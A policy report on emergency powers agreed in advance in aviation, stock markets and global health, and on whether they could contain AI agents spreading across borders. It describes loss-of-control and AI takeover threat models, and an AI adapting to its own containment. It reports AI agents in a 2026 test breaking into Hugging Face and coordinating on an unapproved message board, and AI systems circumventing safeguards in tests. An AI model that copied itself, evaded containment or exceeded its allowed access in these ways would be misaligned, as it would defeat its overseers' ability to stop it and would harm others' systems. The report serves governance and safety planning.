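# Emergency powers agreed in advance in aviation, stock markets and global health, and what they offer for containing AI across borders

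## What emergency authority agreed in advance means

Pre-delegated emergency authority is power that a named actor receives before a crisis and may use during it without asking permission. The actor is usually an office holder, such as the duty manager of a nuclear site or the head of an international agency, but can also be a machine that follows a rule. Air traffic services, stock exchanges, power grids and most national constitutions have such arrangements. Researchers and policy institutes now ask whether governments and companies could agree on something similar for artificial intelligence, so that somebody could stop an AI system that had begun to spread through computer networks in several countries.

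Emergency powers are agreed in advance because a halt is most useful in the first minutes of a market panic or the first days of an epidemic, when the people entitled to order it know least and may be out of reach. If several bodies share the decision, they have no time to negotiate who would bear the losses from a false alarm. The US Department of Energy (DOE), which is responsible for a number of nuclear sites, has issued guidance for when the designated official may be unavailable. Its one-page note, *Establish Pre-Authorization Criteria for Initial Decision Making* (2007), advises sites to authorise an on-duty manager in advance to classify an emergency, notify others and start protecting workers without waiting for that official.

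The delay is longer between states because they have no single chain of command. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), Chatham House, a London policy institute, reviewed the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and COVID-19. It concluded that crises speed up the use of existing mechanisms but rarely create new ones, and that complete improvisation would probably take too long in an AI crisis. The evidence is limited to three cases, which the institute chose to show different styles of response, not to measure speed. Still, it is hard to see how governments could agree within hours on who may order a data centre in another country to shut down if they had never discussed it before.

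### The parts of an emergency power

Emergency planners have already worked out most of what such a power has to specify. The *Delegations of Authority Worksheet* (2024), a form for emergency services from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), has spaces for the position that normally holds an authority, the position that takes it over, the triggering conditions, the procedures and the limits. The *Delegations of Authority Checklist* from FEMA, the US disaster agency, adds the circumstances in which the authority ends. About 90 percent of constitutions also contain emergency provisions, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, a book chapter that compares 351 constitutions past and present. Each provision has to settle similar questions, at least by implication: what counts as an emergency, who declares it, who ends it, who exercises the extra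 powers, what those powers are, and who checks that they are used lawfully.

Put together, and with one addition, these documents yield seven parts:

- Authority: which office, committee or machine may act. CISA's form names positions, so the power survives a holiday or a resignation.
- Trigger: the condition that permits or requires the holder to act, either a measured number or a judgement against written criteria.
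- Order: what the holder may command, and what stays out of bounds.
- Reach: who has to obey.
- Duration: how long the power lasts before it lapses or needs renewal.
- Reopening rule: the condition or procedure that ends the halt.
- Review: who examines the decision afterwards, and with what consequences.

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested eight criteria for raising an international alarm against ten AI incidents. They found that a trigger depends on agreed definitions and on data that somebody holds, and that a gap in either disables it. A developer may notice that someone has stolen a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) but never see the harm that follows on other people's computers. For such cases, Gomez and colleagues want triggers that fire before anyone has confirmed harm, including one for a developer's loss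 of control over its own system. Their test was a desk exercise on incidents they had selected, so it is better evidence of where the criteria fail than of how officials under pressure would apply them.

This report adds reach, meaning whom the authority can bind, to the planners' lists. CISA's form covers one organisation and a constitution covers one state, so in both cases obedience can more or less be taken for granted. Under DOE's guidance, the duty manager can begin protective actions on the site but can only recommend them for the area outside it. An authority working across borders would be limited to recommending nearly everywhere. Kreuder-Sonnen (2019), in *International authority and the emergency problematique*, points out that governments back their emergency powers with coercion, whereas international organisations depend on the acquiescence of those they address, above all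 the most powerful states.

Time limits and reopening rules protect against different things. Time limits restrain the holder of the power. In republican Rome, emergencies expired after six months, and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman has proposed that a parliament should need a larger majority each time it extends one. The share of constitutions that set a fixed period and make any extension depend on the legislature rose from just under 19 percent in 1979 to about 36 percent in 2017, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*. A reopening rule deals with whether the stopped system is safe to restart, which matters because a power can expire on schedule while the danger remains.

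Whether an emergency power works also depends on the system its holder wants to stop. It helps a great deal if the system has a safe state, a condition in which it does little harm while paused. For aircraft, that means being on the ground, because aircraft in the air keep burning fuel. It also helps if the system has a control point, a place where a few people or machines can stop all of it. Without one, the holder of even a well-drafted power can only ask others to stop.

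### Rule, discretion and improvisation

An important difference between emergency powers is who decides to act, and when. Under an automatic rule, someone chooses a threshold in advance, perhaps years before, and a machine applies it, so nobody has to decide on the day. Prior discretion gives a named official the right to act but leaves that official to judge whether an emergency warrants it. In improvisation approved afterwards, someone acts without clear authority and hopes that others will accept it later.

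Automatic rules are the fastest of these. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) gives as examples stock market halts, the automatic disconnection of power grids and the emergency shutdown of nuclear reactors, and recommends the same approach for AI accidents in which systems interact too quickly for people to follow. Gruetzemacher generally advises against using automatic rules to shut down critical infrastructure on a wide scale, because a false alarm could itself be a catastrophe. Automatic rules also do not suit an AI that works against the people trying to stop it. For that case, Gruetzemacher prefers a series of deliberate measures, which officials authorise at progressively higher levels and keep in force until they have verified that the threat is gone. These measures are a form of prior discretion and bring back some of the delay that automatic rules remove.

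Improvisation is common in practice. On the morning of 11 September 2001 an American general told a subordinate to launch fighter aircraft and get permission later, according to Fox News' *Summary of Flights Hijacked on 9/11*. Kreuder-Sonnen describes a larger case. Until 2005 the World Health Organization (WHO) could publish only information about an outbreak that the affected states had approved. In April 2003, during the epidemic of SARS, a new and sometimes fatal form of pneumonia, it warned travellers to postpone non-essential journeys to Hong Kong and the Chinese province of Guangdong, and soon extended the warning to ten areas in all. It had no mandate for this, and China objected fiercely. Transmission between people stopped within months of the disease's discovery, and most states judged the intervention a success. In 2005 they wrote an emergency power into the revised health regulations,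 which gave the WHO prior discretion where it had previously improvised.

The SARS case is some evidence against the view that improvisation is too slow. But the disease had emerged the previous November, so the warnings came about five months into the outbreak. The measures also placed no burden on powerful states, Kreuder-Sonnen notes, except those such as China and Canada whose territory was listed. An order to disconnect large data centres would burden powerful states heavily, so their acquiescence would be harder to get after the fact.

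Another reason to settle duration and review early is that emergency powers can outlast the emergency. Kreuder-Sonnen traces how powers that the UN Security Council, WHO and the European Union assumed in a crisis later became permanent or were becoming so. The cases show that this happens in very different institutions, but not how often, because Kreuder-Sonnen chose them as examples of the pattern.

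Real arrangements mix the types. The health regulations leave the decision to raise the alarm to one official's judgement, but they also contain an automatic element. Gomez and colleagues observe that a state must notify WHO of even a single case of smallpox.

### Three precedents

On 11 September 2001 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, issued the first nationwide ground stop, which keeps aircraft from taking off but does not require those already flying to land. After a hijacked plane struck the Pentagon, the FAA ordered all aircraft to land. More than 4,500 were in the air, and by 12:16 p.m. the sky was clear of commercial and private flights. Dwyre calls this the first unplanned shutdown of US airspace in *Shutting Down the Sky*, an account from the US National Archives. That description leaves open how much of the shutdown relied on authority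 that someone already held.

US stock markets have an automatic rule, called a market-wide circuit breaker, that halts all share trading when the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 7, 13 or 20 percent below the previous day's close. Nobody has to decide that a panic is under way, and every trader can know the thresholds beforehand. Halting trading is tolerably safe because investors keep their shares while they wait, although anyone who urgently needs cash cannot sell.

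Habibi, Eccleston-Turner and Burci (2025), in *The 2024 Amendments to the International Health Regulations*, describe the Regulations as the only near-universal legal framework against the international spread of disease. The Regulations rely on judgement. Under Article 12, the Director-General of WHO can declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), and WHO then issues temporary recommendations, which do not bind states. Amendments in force since September 2025 add a higher level of alarm, the pandemic emergency, for especially widespread and acute outbreaks of communicable disease. WHO has no control point, because closing an airport or a border is up to governments.

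### The AI case

The case to compare with these involves AI agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps by running code and operating other software. Suppose such agents are running on computers in several countries and are copying themselves to new machines, attacking other systems, or both. The company that built the underlying model can shut down its own servers, a cloud provider can close the accounts it knows about, and a government can give orders to firms on its territory, but none of them can stop all the copies.

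At its worst this becomes loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines that as one or more general-purpose AI systems coming to "operate outside of anyone's control", where people could regain control only at extreme cost or not at all. A misbehaving agent that its owner switches off, or that a single cloud provider can shut out, does not meet this definition. According to the report, loss of control would require systems capable of undermining human control, a propensity to use that capability, and a setting that gives them the access to do so. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is.

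Containment means cutting an AI system off from the networks, computers or power it needs to keep operating or spread, without necessarily destroying it. Gruetzemacher treats removing the threat as a separate, later task, since a contained AI may lie dormant and resume when the connections come back. Containment can help only while regaining control is still possible, so acting early is important. Gruetzemacher describes a short period in which a highly capable system has escaped its operators but still depends on computers that people can identify, because it has not yet built up redundant copies. A separate scenario involves a swarm of less capable agents spread over cloud servers and household devices. Together they are hard to eradicate, because they are so widespread, copy themselves and adapt to evade removal.

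According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, loss of control is more likely to emerge gradually than in an instant. A gradual onset would leave more time to deliberate, but it would make the trigger for emergency powers harder to define, because no single day would look like the start of the emergency. Some incidents could begin suddenly and others gradually, and a power drafted for one kind might work badly for the other.

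Parts of such an arrangement already exist. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) describes internal triggers that oblige Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to tighten their own safeguards as their models grow more capable. Each trigger applies only to the company that adopted it, and in a crisis the firms would hold some of the necessary conversations for the first time. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends that governments assign a lead institution to each class of AI crisis beforehand. It also notes that cutting off compute is easier for the country where the computers are. A country could therefore suffer badly from an attack and have very few computers of its own to switch off.

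Some parts of the older arrangements may still work for containing AI, but others relied on conditions that a computer network or an AI opponent lacks. In 2001, air traffic controllers could speak to the pilots of most of the aircraft they wanted to land, and those pilots had every reason to cooperate. US trading venues all follow the same halt. WHO can publish its recommendations without helping a virus avoid them, whereas a capable AI agent might well read the plan for its own containment and adapt to it.

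## The case for agreeing AI emergency powers in advance

One argument for settling AI emergency powers now is that an AI incident may spread faster than governments can negotiate, and a late halt may do more harm than a short one ordered by mistake. Another is that governments will agree more easily while nobody knows whose computers a halt would stop. If they wait, they will have to rely on the institutions they have when the crisis comes, and few of those have a mandate to stop an AI system.

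Versions of this argument go back at least to *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), which urged the US government to write plans for specific scenarios, including an AI system that escapes human control. It suggested "red lines" or triggers for activating the plans, and called for regular drills, a clearer division of duties between agencies and a fast way to warn other countries.

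### What past crises suggest

The Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), makes the most developed argument against relying on improvisation. It argues that authority briefly concentrates and vetoes weaken in a crisis, but that a decision still needs a means of carrying it out, such as a legal mandate, an international forum or an emergency procedure, and crises rarely produce new ones.

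The response to the financial crisis of 2007–08 relied on institutions that already existed. Central banks and finance ministries could coordinate emergency lending, bank guarantees and bailouts. Even the Financial Stability Board, which came out of the crisis, succeeded an older forum. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, the International Atomic Energy Agency gave governments a place to negotiate binding safety conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked.

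WannaCry is the case most like a spreading AI system. Within a day the ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries. Britain's recently founded National Cyber Security Centre coordinated the response with private firms, but some hospital trusts shut down their own systems because central advice had not reached them early enough. By evening an independent researcher had stopped the spread by buying a domain name. Wilkinson and colleagues say that the attack led to little international governance because no institution had jurisdiction or a prepared mechanism. That may be right, but the researcher who stopped the attack was improvising. Planners could hardly count on such an easy fix for a capable AI agent.

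COVID-19 fits the argument less well, because a mechanism already existed. WHO declared an emergency in January 2020, but governments still acted separately. Wilkinson and colleagues blame the dispute over the origins of the virus, the politicisation of expertise and WHO's lack of any means of enforcement. The cases therefore support the claim that governments fall back on the institutions they have, but give much less reason to think that governments will obey a power agreed in advance. The paper is also mainly about how governments adopt lasting rules after a crisis, which is a different task from stopping an AI system while it spreads.

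### The argument from speed

Official incident reporting is slow compared with how fast WannaCry spread on its first day. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) lists the deadlines for AI developers. California allows 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York will allow 72 hours for safety incidents from January 2027. The EU's voluntary code of practice allows two days after a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five after a serious cybersecurity breach. A regulator who waited for the formal report might not receive it until an agent had reached as many machines as WannaCry did, and governments could only start negotiating after that.

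Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) give a further reason for haste in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the American research organisation RAND. They warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

They also find gaps in detection, which limit what an advance agreement can achieve. Developers look for danger mainly by testing models before release and monitoring them afterwards, with little outside checking, and a model may behave differently in tests than in use. Openly available models are even harder to monitor, because other people can modify and run them with little oversight. Pre-delegated authority shortens only the time between detection and action. A duty officer with the power to act within the hour would still be three weeks late if an agent had been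 copying itself unnoticed for that long.

The argument also depends on delay doing more harm than a short, mistaken halt. This is plausible for loss of control, since operators can restart a data centre they stopped in error but may never regain control of a system that has escaped. Wilkinson and colleagues observe that the harm in a crisis often depends on how quickly people respond, but they do not weigh this against the harm from false alarms.

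### Agreeing before anyone knows who will lose

Governments negotiate under less pressure before a crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that they do not have to find money at once or settle the most contentious questions, and can show that they take preparation seriously without committing to everything. COVID-19 suggests how negotiations might go during a crisis. Once the pandemic had begun, governments blamed each other for it and competed for vaccines.

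Holden Karnofsky makes a related argument in his work on "if-then commitments", which Zhang and colleagues summarise. In such a commitment, a developer promises to have particular safeguards in place if a model reaches a particular capability. People who disagree about whether the danger is near can still accept the same promise, because it requires little of the developer until the condition is met. Governments could agree in the same way, since one that thinks loss of control is a remote prospect would expect to give up little by accepting a rule for that event.

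However, everyone already knows that a rule for shutting down large data centres would burden the US and China most, because they have most of the leading AI companies and much of the computing power. Wilkinson and colleagues themselves think that binding agreement is close to impossible at present. In their account, the US sees no reason to constrain its industry through treaties, and China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to model weights and training processes. They call preparing for a crisis a second-best approach, for when governments will not agree on proper rules beforehand.

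A commitment made in advance can be withdrawn before it is needed. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems (roughly, that one company's restraint achieves little if its competitors carry on). Zhang and colleagues see this as a reason to put such commitments into law. It is also a reason to doubt that a voluntary emergency agreement would last until it was needed.

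### What the proposals would put in place

Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to have treaty texts ready for use. Their model is the 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. The amendment phases down chemicals called hydrofluorocarbons. The US had led the drafting of a text years before governments were ready to adopt the amendment, and this sped up the final agreement. An AI text would fix its scope, main obligations and technical language in advance, and would be divided into modules so that governments could pick the parts that suited the crisis. Agreed red lines would set out unacceptable levels and types of risk, and crossing one would activate a protocol such as threat reporting.

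The Kigali Amendment is good evidence that a draft saves negotiating time, but weak evidence about emergencies, because governments had years to phase down the chemicals and would have hours to stop an AI agent. The proposal also postpones decisions on enforcement, the sharing of burdens and the limits on sovereignty until states approve the text and bring it into force. Those decisions are most of what governments would need to settle for a cross-border halt. Until they did, the draft treaty would give nobody emergency powers.

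The paper's proposals for national governments come closer. Each government would have contingency powers that take effect automatically when predefined conditions are met. Officials could then demand data quickly, temporarily restrict how companies operate and open international channels. Courts and transparency rules would guard against misuse. This arrangement combines the automatic and deliberate responses that Gruetzemacher separates, because a rule activates the powers and officials decide how to use them. The powers would normally apply only within each country's borders.

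Wilkinson and colleagues propose connecting the national systems through AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models in several countries. The institutes already do joint research and have agreements with leading developers that give them access other institutions lack. They would also be given formal duties in a crisis and rapid-response teams that work across borders, starting among countries that already trust each other, such as members of the G7 or the Five Eyes intelligence network. Starting with allies is realistic, but it would leave out China, and an incident might well involve Chinese models or computers.

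The paper also recommends that developers build in "kill switches" that shut a model down or pause its use, and agree on joint responses for when a red line is crossed. Another recommendation is for "circuit breakers", which are devices inside a model that interrupt dangerous outputs and have little in common with the stock market rule except the name.

In 2025, Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and no consensus on which capabilities or warning signs mattered most. They recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition and a set of detection criteria, and that governments improve the tracking of computing resources. They also recommend that developers write escalation protocols, practise them regularly and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. These steps would help whoever held an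 emergency power, but they do not settle who that should be. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found that the administration's AI Action Plan also left uncertainty about authority within the US government.

### China's emergency framework

The idea also appears outside the West, in Chinese law, which divides emergency management into the four phases of preparation, early warning, response and rebuilding. Officials have used this framework for natural disasters, severe accidents and outbreaks of disease. In February 2025, a new national emergency plan included AI security incidents, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases, among the areas that need monitoring and prevention. In September 2025, TC260, the national committee for information security standards, published guidelines that apply the four phases to generative AI services, with ten categories of incident and four levels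 of severity.

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Chinese universities, propose extending this system to catastrophic AI risks. They want regulators to require internal triggers like those Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have adopted for themselves. If a model crossed a threshold of dangerous capability, its developer would take measures it had already planned, to avoid "the chaos of formulating responses during a crisis".

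Most of the proposal concerns the first two phases. It gives more attention to measures like fire-resistant building codes than to measures like fire escapes, and a halt is closer to a fire escape. For the response phase, it suggests that developers suspend access to critically dangerous models, and that cloud and data centre companies cut off the hardware an AI system needs to spread. It does not specify who would give the order.

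Chinese regulators have shown they can act quickly at home. After OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread through technology companies and local governments in early 2026, central authorities moved to restrict it at state-owned enterprises and government agencies, citing data security. But the state controls those organisations, and the software was not trying to evade the authorities. Chinese and Western planners now use similar thresholds, drills and warning systems, which might make it easier to write a trigger that both sides recognise, though getting either side to obey an order from the other would be much harder.

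### What governments had agreed by late 2026

International interest grew quickly in the autumn of 2026. On 16 September, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that isolated and unverifiable voluntary pauses would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) followed five days later and referred to recent cases of AI systems circumventing safeguards in tests and exploiting vulnerabilities. Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The same month, technology executives in the US signed an agreement with President Trump that relied mainly on self-regulation, according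 to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

The Paris Call of 9 November is the most relevant to emergencies. Its text, available as the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine governments, including France, Britain and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The US, China, Google and Meta are not on the list. The signatories commit to information sharing and early warning, and call rapid alert systems essential. They also see value in common categories for incidents and timely information about serious ones, including failures to control AI. They set no deadline for an alert and no common limit on risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports a complaint from the French group CeSIA that the text is too weak.

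In the Paris Call, developers commit to having mechanisms that can shut down model operations "within their control", including during training and internal use. Each developer therefore keeps authority over its own systems, and the commitment does not cover copies running on somebody else's machines. The text sets no conditions under which a developer must use the mechanisms, and no rule for restarting operations afterwards. The signatories go no further on joint action than exploring whether "a cooperation mechanism would help".

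At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres urged governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports. Governments could start with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy before the Security Council, arguing that people trust those technologies because their makers are held to account, Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. He did not mention emergency halts in the comparison.

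Neither the Paris Call nor the proposals from Guterres and the 21 countries give anyone the power to order a halt across borders. Anyone who wanted to stop copies of an AI system in another country would have to persuade that country's government and companies to act, and the Paris Call would at best help raise the alarm sooner.

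## The case that the precedents fit only part of the AI problem

Even if governments agreed on who may order a halt across borders, the power might not work as well for AI as similar powers have for stock markets or airspace. An AI system might resist the halt, governments might ignore the order, and the holder of the power might misuse it or refuse to give it up. Only the first of these concerns comes from work on AI. Lawyers and political scientists developed the others by studying international organisations, so applying them to AI takes some inference.

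### Accidents and adversaries

In a framework published in May 2026, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidental loss of control and deliberate escalation for adversarial loss of control. Accidental loss of control results from the way systems are connected or from how far people depend on them. For example, many agents might compete for electricity or money until it runs short. In an adversarial loss of control, an advanced system works to undermine human control.

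A fast accident should stop once a circuit breaker cuts the connections that drive it, and people can then investigate and reset quickly. But an adversary will adapt to the cut, so Gruetzemacher borrows the idea of an escalation ladder from nuclear strategy. Officials hold each step of the ladder until they have completed their checks.

The category of accidents also includes a society that comes to depend on AI over many years and loses the skills to manage without it. A circuit breaker would do little good there, because people could not simply return to the way they lived before.

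Gruetzemacher also sorts incidents into three classes, according to how much critical infrastructure the response would restrict.

| Class | Extent of the restrictions | Measures against an accident | Measures against an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data centre | Automatic kill switches, isolated test environments, points at which a human must approve | Closer monitoring, targeted isolation, AI tools that counter the rogue system |
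| 1 | Substantial limits on computing, networks or robots | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks, controls on computing power | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, a coordinated international response |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, disconnection across borders | Shutdown of power and production, despite catastrophic collateral damage |

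Officials should move up a class only when the harm from the incident is roughly as large as the harm the stronger measures would do. For Class 2, the harm from the incident would have to be very large, because a shutdown could disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people. Gruetzemacher would accept an automatic trigger at this level only in extreme circumstances, such as when the incident has already damaged people's ability to respond. The rule is hard to apply early on, because a system that has just escaped has done little harm. Officials would have to act on the harm they expect, which in the first hour is largely a guess.

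They would also have to guess which kind of incident they were facing. Gruetzemacher leaves detection out of the framework and acknowledges that the framework does not explain how to tell an accident from an attack. One of the accident scenarios involves AI systems whose combined behaviour resembles an attack, although none of them intends one.

An incident in July 2026 shows how long it can take to establish which AI was responsible for an attack and what it did. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the agents carried out about 17,600 actions over two and a half days. OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to discover that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.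 Three outside investigators later spent six days at OpenAI trying to understand what the agents had done (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). OpenAI and two research firms did not publish their findings until 26 August (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026).

Even with those findings, the incident is hard to classify. The agents coordinated on an unapproved message board, which resembles the unplanned coordination that Gruetzemacher treats as an accident. They also broke into another company's computers, which looks adversarial.

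One reply is that catastrophic incidents may be easier to recognise than smaller ones, as Gruetzemacher suggests. That may be true once a catastrophe is well under way, but its first hour could look much like the start of a minor incident.

A better reply is that the first step is often the same for an accident and an adversary. At Class 0 the sensible first step is to isolate the system, so a duty officer could do that and leave the classification to others. The dangerous mistake would come later, if someone mistook an adversary for an accident and reconnected the system after a quick reset. This reply is weaker at Class 1 and above, because each hour of precautionary isolation itself does a lot of damage.

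The objection is to copying the stock market rule for every kind of AI incident, not to preparing. Gruetzemacher thinks governments and companies could install circuit breakers now with fairly little political difficulty. Escalation would need authorisation at the level of national security, which governments would also have to arrange in advance.

### Rules without political will

In *A Lesson Not Learned* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), Reza Khabook, a doctoral researcher in law at the University of Cologne, argues that well-designed emergency rules fail if states lack the will to follow them. Khabook's example is the Ebola emergency that WHO declared on 17 May 2026. The formal part of the system worked quickly, because the Director-General acted before convening the expert committee, the first time a Director-General had done so. Several governments nevertheless responded with blanket travel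 restrictions, and earlier aid cuts had weakened the networks that detect outbreaks.

If that holds for AI, a government could sign an agreement on emergency halts and then refuse to switch off its own companies' data centres. The Ebola case is only moderate evidence for this, because Khabook looks mainly at Western donors and the European Union in the first weeks after the declaration, and WHO's recommendations did not bind them. States might treat a binding order differently, though they would be more reluctant to agree to one.

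Khabook also describes contrary evidence from COVID-19, when governments regularly cited WHO's declarations in emergency decrees and courts considered them when judging whether restrictions were lawful. A non-binding declaration can therefore still carry a good deal of authority inside a country.

*WHO decides on the exception?* (Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen, 2014) reports that, in the 2009 swine flu pandemic, 22 European governments had signed advance contracts for vaccines that depended on the declaration of a pandemic. WHO's alert directly activated 11 of them, and those governments had to buy large amounts of vaccine that they did not use. WHO had no power to order the purchases, but the governments had already committed themselves to making them.

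An AI alarm could work similarly. A government could require cloud providers, by law or by contract, to suspend certain accounts once a named body declared an emergency. It would then need political will before the crisis, when advocates of advance agreement assume it is easier to find. The government could still suspend the law when an emergency came, but it would have to do so openly and quickly.

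Other replies are meant to reduce how much governments have to agree on. The ready-made protocols that Chatham House proposes would let existing institutions respond without a comprehensive treaty. A proposal in Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, calls for a standing response network of national AI safety institutes, including China's, whose members would have to exchange data within 24 to 48 hours whenever harm from AI crossed a border. These plans are more realistic than a treaty on shutdowns, partly because they require much less of governments, which could share incident data without agreeing to disconnect anything.

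### Powers that outlast the emergency

The objection from abuse assumes that emergency powers work, perhaps too well. Kreuder-Sonnen distinguishes the slow growth of international organisations from "authority leaps", in which an organisation abruptly takes on new powers and cites the crisis as justification. These powers tend to persist because the strongest states have usually supported or at least tolerated them, and can block attempts to take them back. Rules that require unanimity or large majorities also make the powers hard to revoke. And since international courts are weak, an organisation can treat what it did in one crisis as a precedent for the next.

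The UN Security Council had previously dealt with particular conflicts, but after the attacks of 11 September 2001 it passed Resolution 1373, which imposed general counter-terrorism duties on every state, with no end date. Some of the duties came from a treaty that only a minority of states had ratified. The US, which had drafted most of the resolution, did not have to make any adjustments itself. When the Council used the same method in 2004 for weapons of mass destruction, many states objected, including Brazil, India and Pakistan, but they could not stop it. By 2014 hardly anyone outside universities criticised the method.

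An AI halt would be different because the US and China would be among its main targets. By Kreuder-Sonnen's reasoning, they would have a strong incentive to keep such a power weak. An emergency power is probably more likely to become permanent if strong states can use it against others, for instance by cutting off the computing capacity that poorer countries rent from abroad.

Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen describe an "emergency trap", in which an organisation that has the power to declare an emergency faces fewer obstacles to declaring another and more pressure to do so. In 2009 WHO removed severity from its description of a pandemic shortly before it declared one. It kept the names of its expert advisers secret, and many of them turned out to have close ties to drug companies. A later review found no direct evidence that industry had influenced WHO's decisions, but criticised the secrecy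 and the handling of conflicts of interest. The episode is weak evidence of abuse but much better evidence that secrecy damages trust. An AI emergency committee would face similar conflicts of interest, since many of the people who understand the most advanced models work for the companies that build them.

However, Kreuder-Sonnen does not think that emergency powers always become permanent. *International Organizations' Emergency Powers*, an E-International Relations summary of a later book by Kreuder-Sonnen, describes cases in which opponents cut them back. The Security Council had imposed sanctions on terrorism suspects without giving them any legal remedy. The EU's top court struck down the European measures implementing the sanctions in 2008, and the Security Council eventually accepted some limits, although most of its permanent members had wanted to keep the powers. WHO also lost some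 authority after the swine flu. According to the summary, opponents tend to win when the sense of crisis has faded and the measures clearly violate individual rights.

Good design could make that depend less on luck. In *EU Crisis Management* (Kreuder-Sonnen, Schmidt and colleagues, 2022), Kreuder-Sonnen proposes that one body should declare an emergency and another should use the powers. The powers would lapse unless a representative assembly renewed them periodically, by a larger majority each time, as Ackerman proposed. They could not affect some rights and areas of policy, and courts could review every measure. Until such rules exist, parliaments should at least insist on expiry dates.

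Jonathan White, a political scientist at the London School of Economics, answers in the same volume that having emergency powers encourages leaders to use them, because anyone who opposes their use in a crisis looks complacent. Leaders could also sidestep the limits, for example by letting one emergency lapse and pressing for a new one. White adds that leaders with such powers in reserve have less reason to tackle the underlying problem. Völkerrechtsblog's *The limits of emergency mechanisms* (2014) makes the related point that WHO's emergency mechanisms are essential in an outbreak, but that it is misleading to think about crises only in those terms. Governments might likewise treat an AI shutdown plan as a substitute for testing models properly.

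In *Does Europe Need an Emergency Constitution?*, Kreuder-Sonnen (2023) concedes that only a fundamental overhaul of the EU's constitution could solve the scheme's practical problems. Even so, White's argument does not show that leaving the powers undefined would be safer, because leaders who would evade written limits would presumably also act without written authority.

The safeguards have drawbacks in an AI emergency. If a separate body has to vote before anyone can act, the first hours are lost. Governments could let the holder of the powers act alone for a day, for example, and require a vote for anything longer. But an expiry date is hard to reconcile with Gruetzemacher's advice to hold each measure until the checks are complete, because an adversarial AI could wait for the measure to expire.

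### The points in dispute

Supporters and sceptics of advance agreement disagree on several questions that the three precedents can help to answer:

- What made past halts fast? The case for advance agreement gives most of the credit to authority and procedures that existed beforehand. If willing operators and improvisation did most of the work, a signed agreement would add less speed than its supporters expect.
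- What should trigger a halt? A measured number is quick and hard to manipulate for political ends, but it may miss an unfamiliar kind of incident. An official's judgement is more flexible and leaves more room for both hesitation and abuse.
- Who obeys? Khabook's argument suggests that governments comply when it suits them. The vaccine contracts suggest that they can commit themselves in advance, at least when the cost is only money.
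- How does a halt end? A quick reset limits the damage from a false alarm, and a long halt limits the damage from an adversary. Expiry dates protect against the holder of the power but not against the AI.
- Can an opponent exploit the halt? A published trigger could show an AI system what to avoid, or how to provoke a costly shutdown. Gruetzemacher wants a compromised circuit breaker to disconnect by default, which is safer against an escape but would help an attacker whose aim is disruption.
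- Where would a network halt act? Gruetzemacher's Class 1 measures assume that the AI depends on infrastructure that the authorities can reach and control. A sophisticated system may have spread to household devices, and then even a well-obeyed order to data centres would miss part of it.

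## Whether prior authority made the 2001 airspace closure fast

On 11 September 2001, air traffic controllers cleared civil aircraft from US skies within hours of the first attack. A member of the official inquiry doubted that the manager who gave the main order had the power to do so, and the plan that officials had written for clearing the skies seems to have been in an archive at the time. Both points make the closure weaker evidence for supporters of advance agreement, who could cite it to show that a halt works when somebody already has the power to order one.

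### The morning of the attacks

The FAA controlled long-distance air traffic through 22 regional centres. A national Command Center in Herndon, Virginia, managed the flow of traffic between them, and headquarters in Washington was responsible for the whole system. The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, found that the centres often worked independently, so each knew only part of what was happening.

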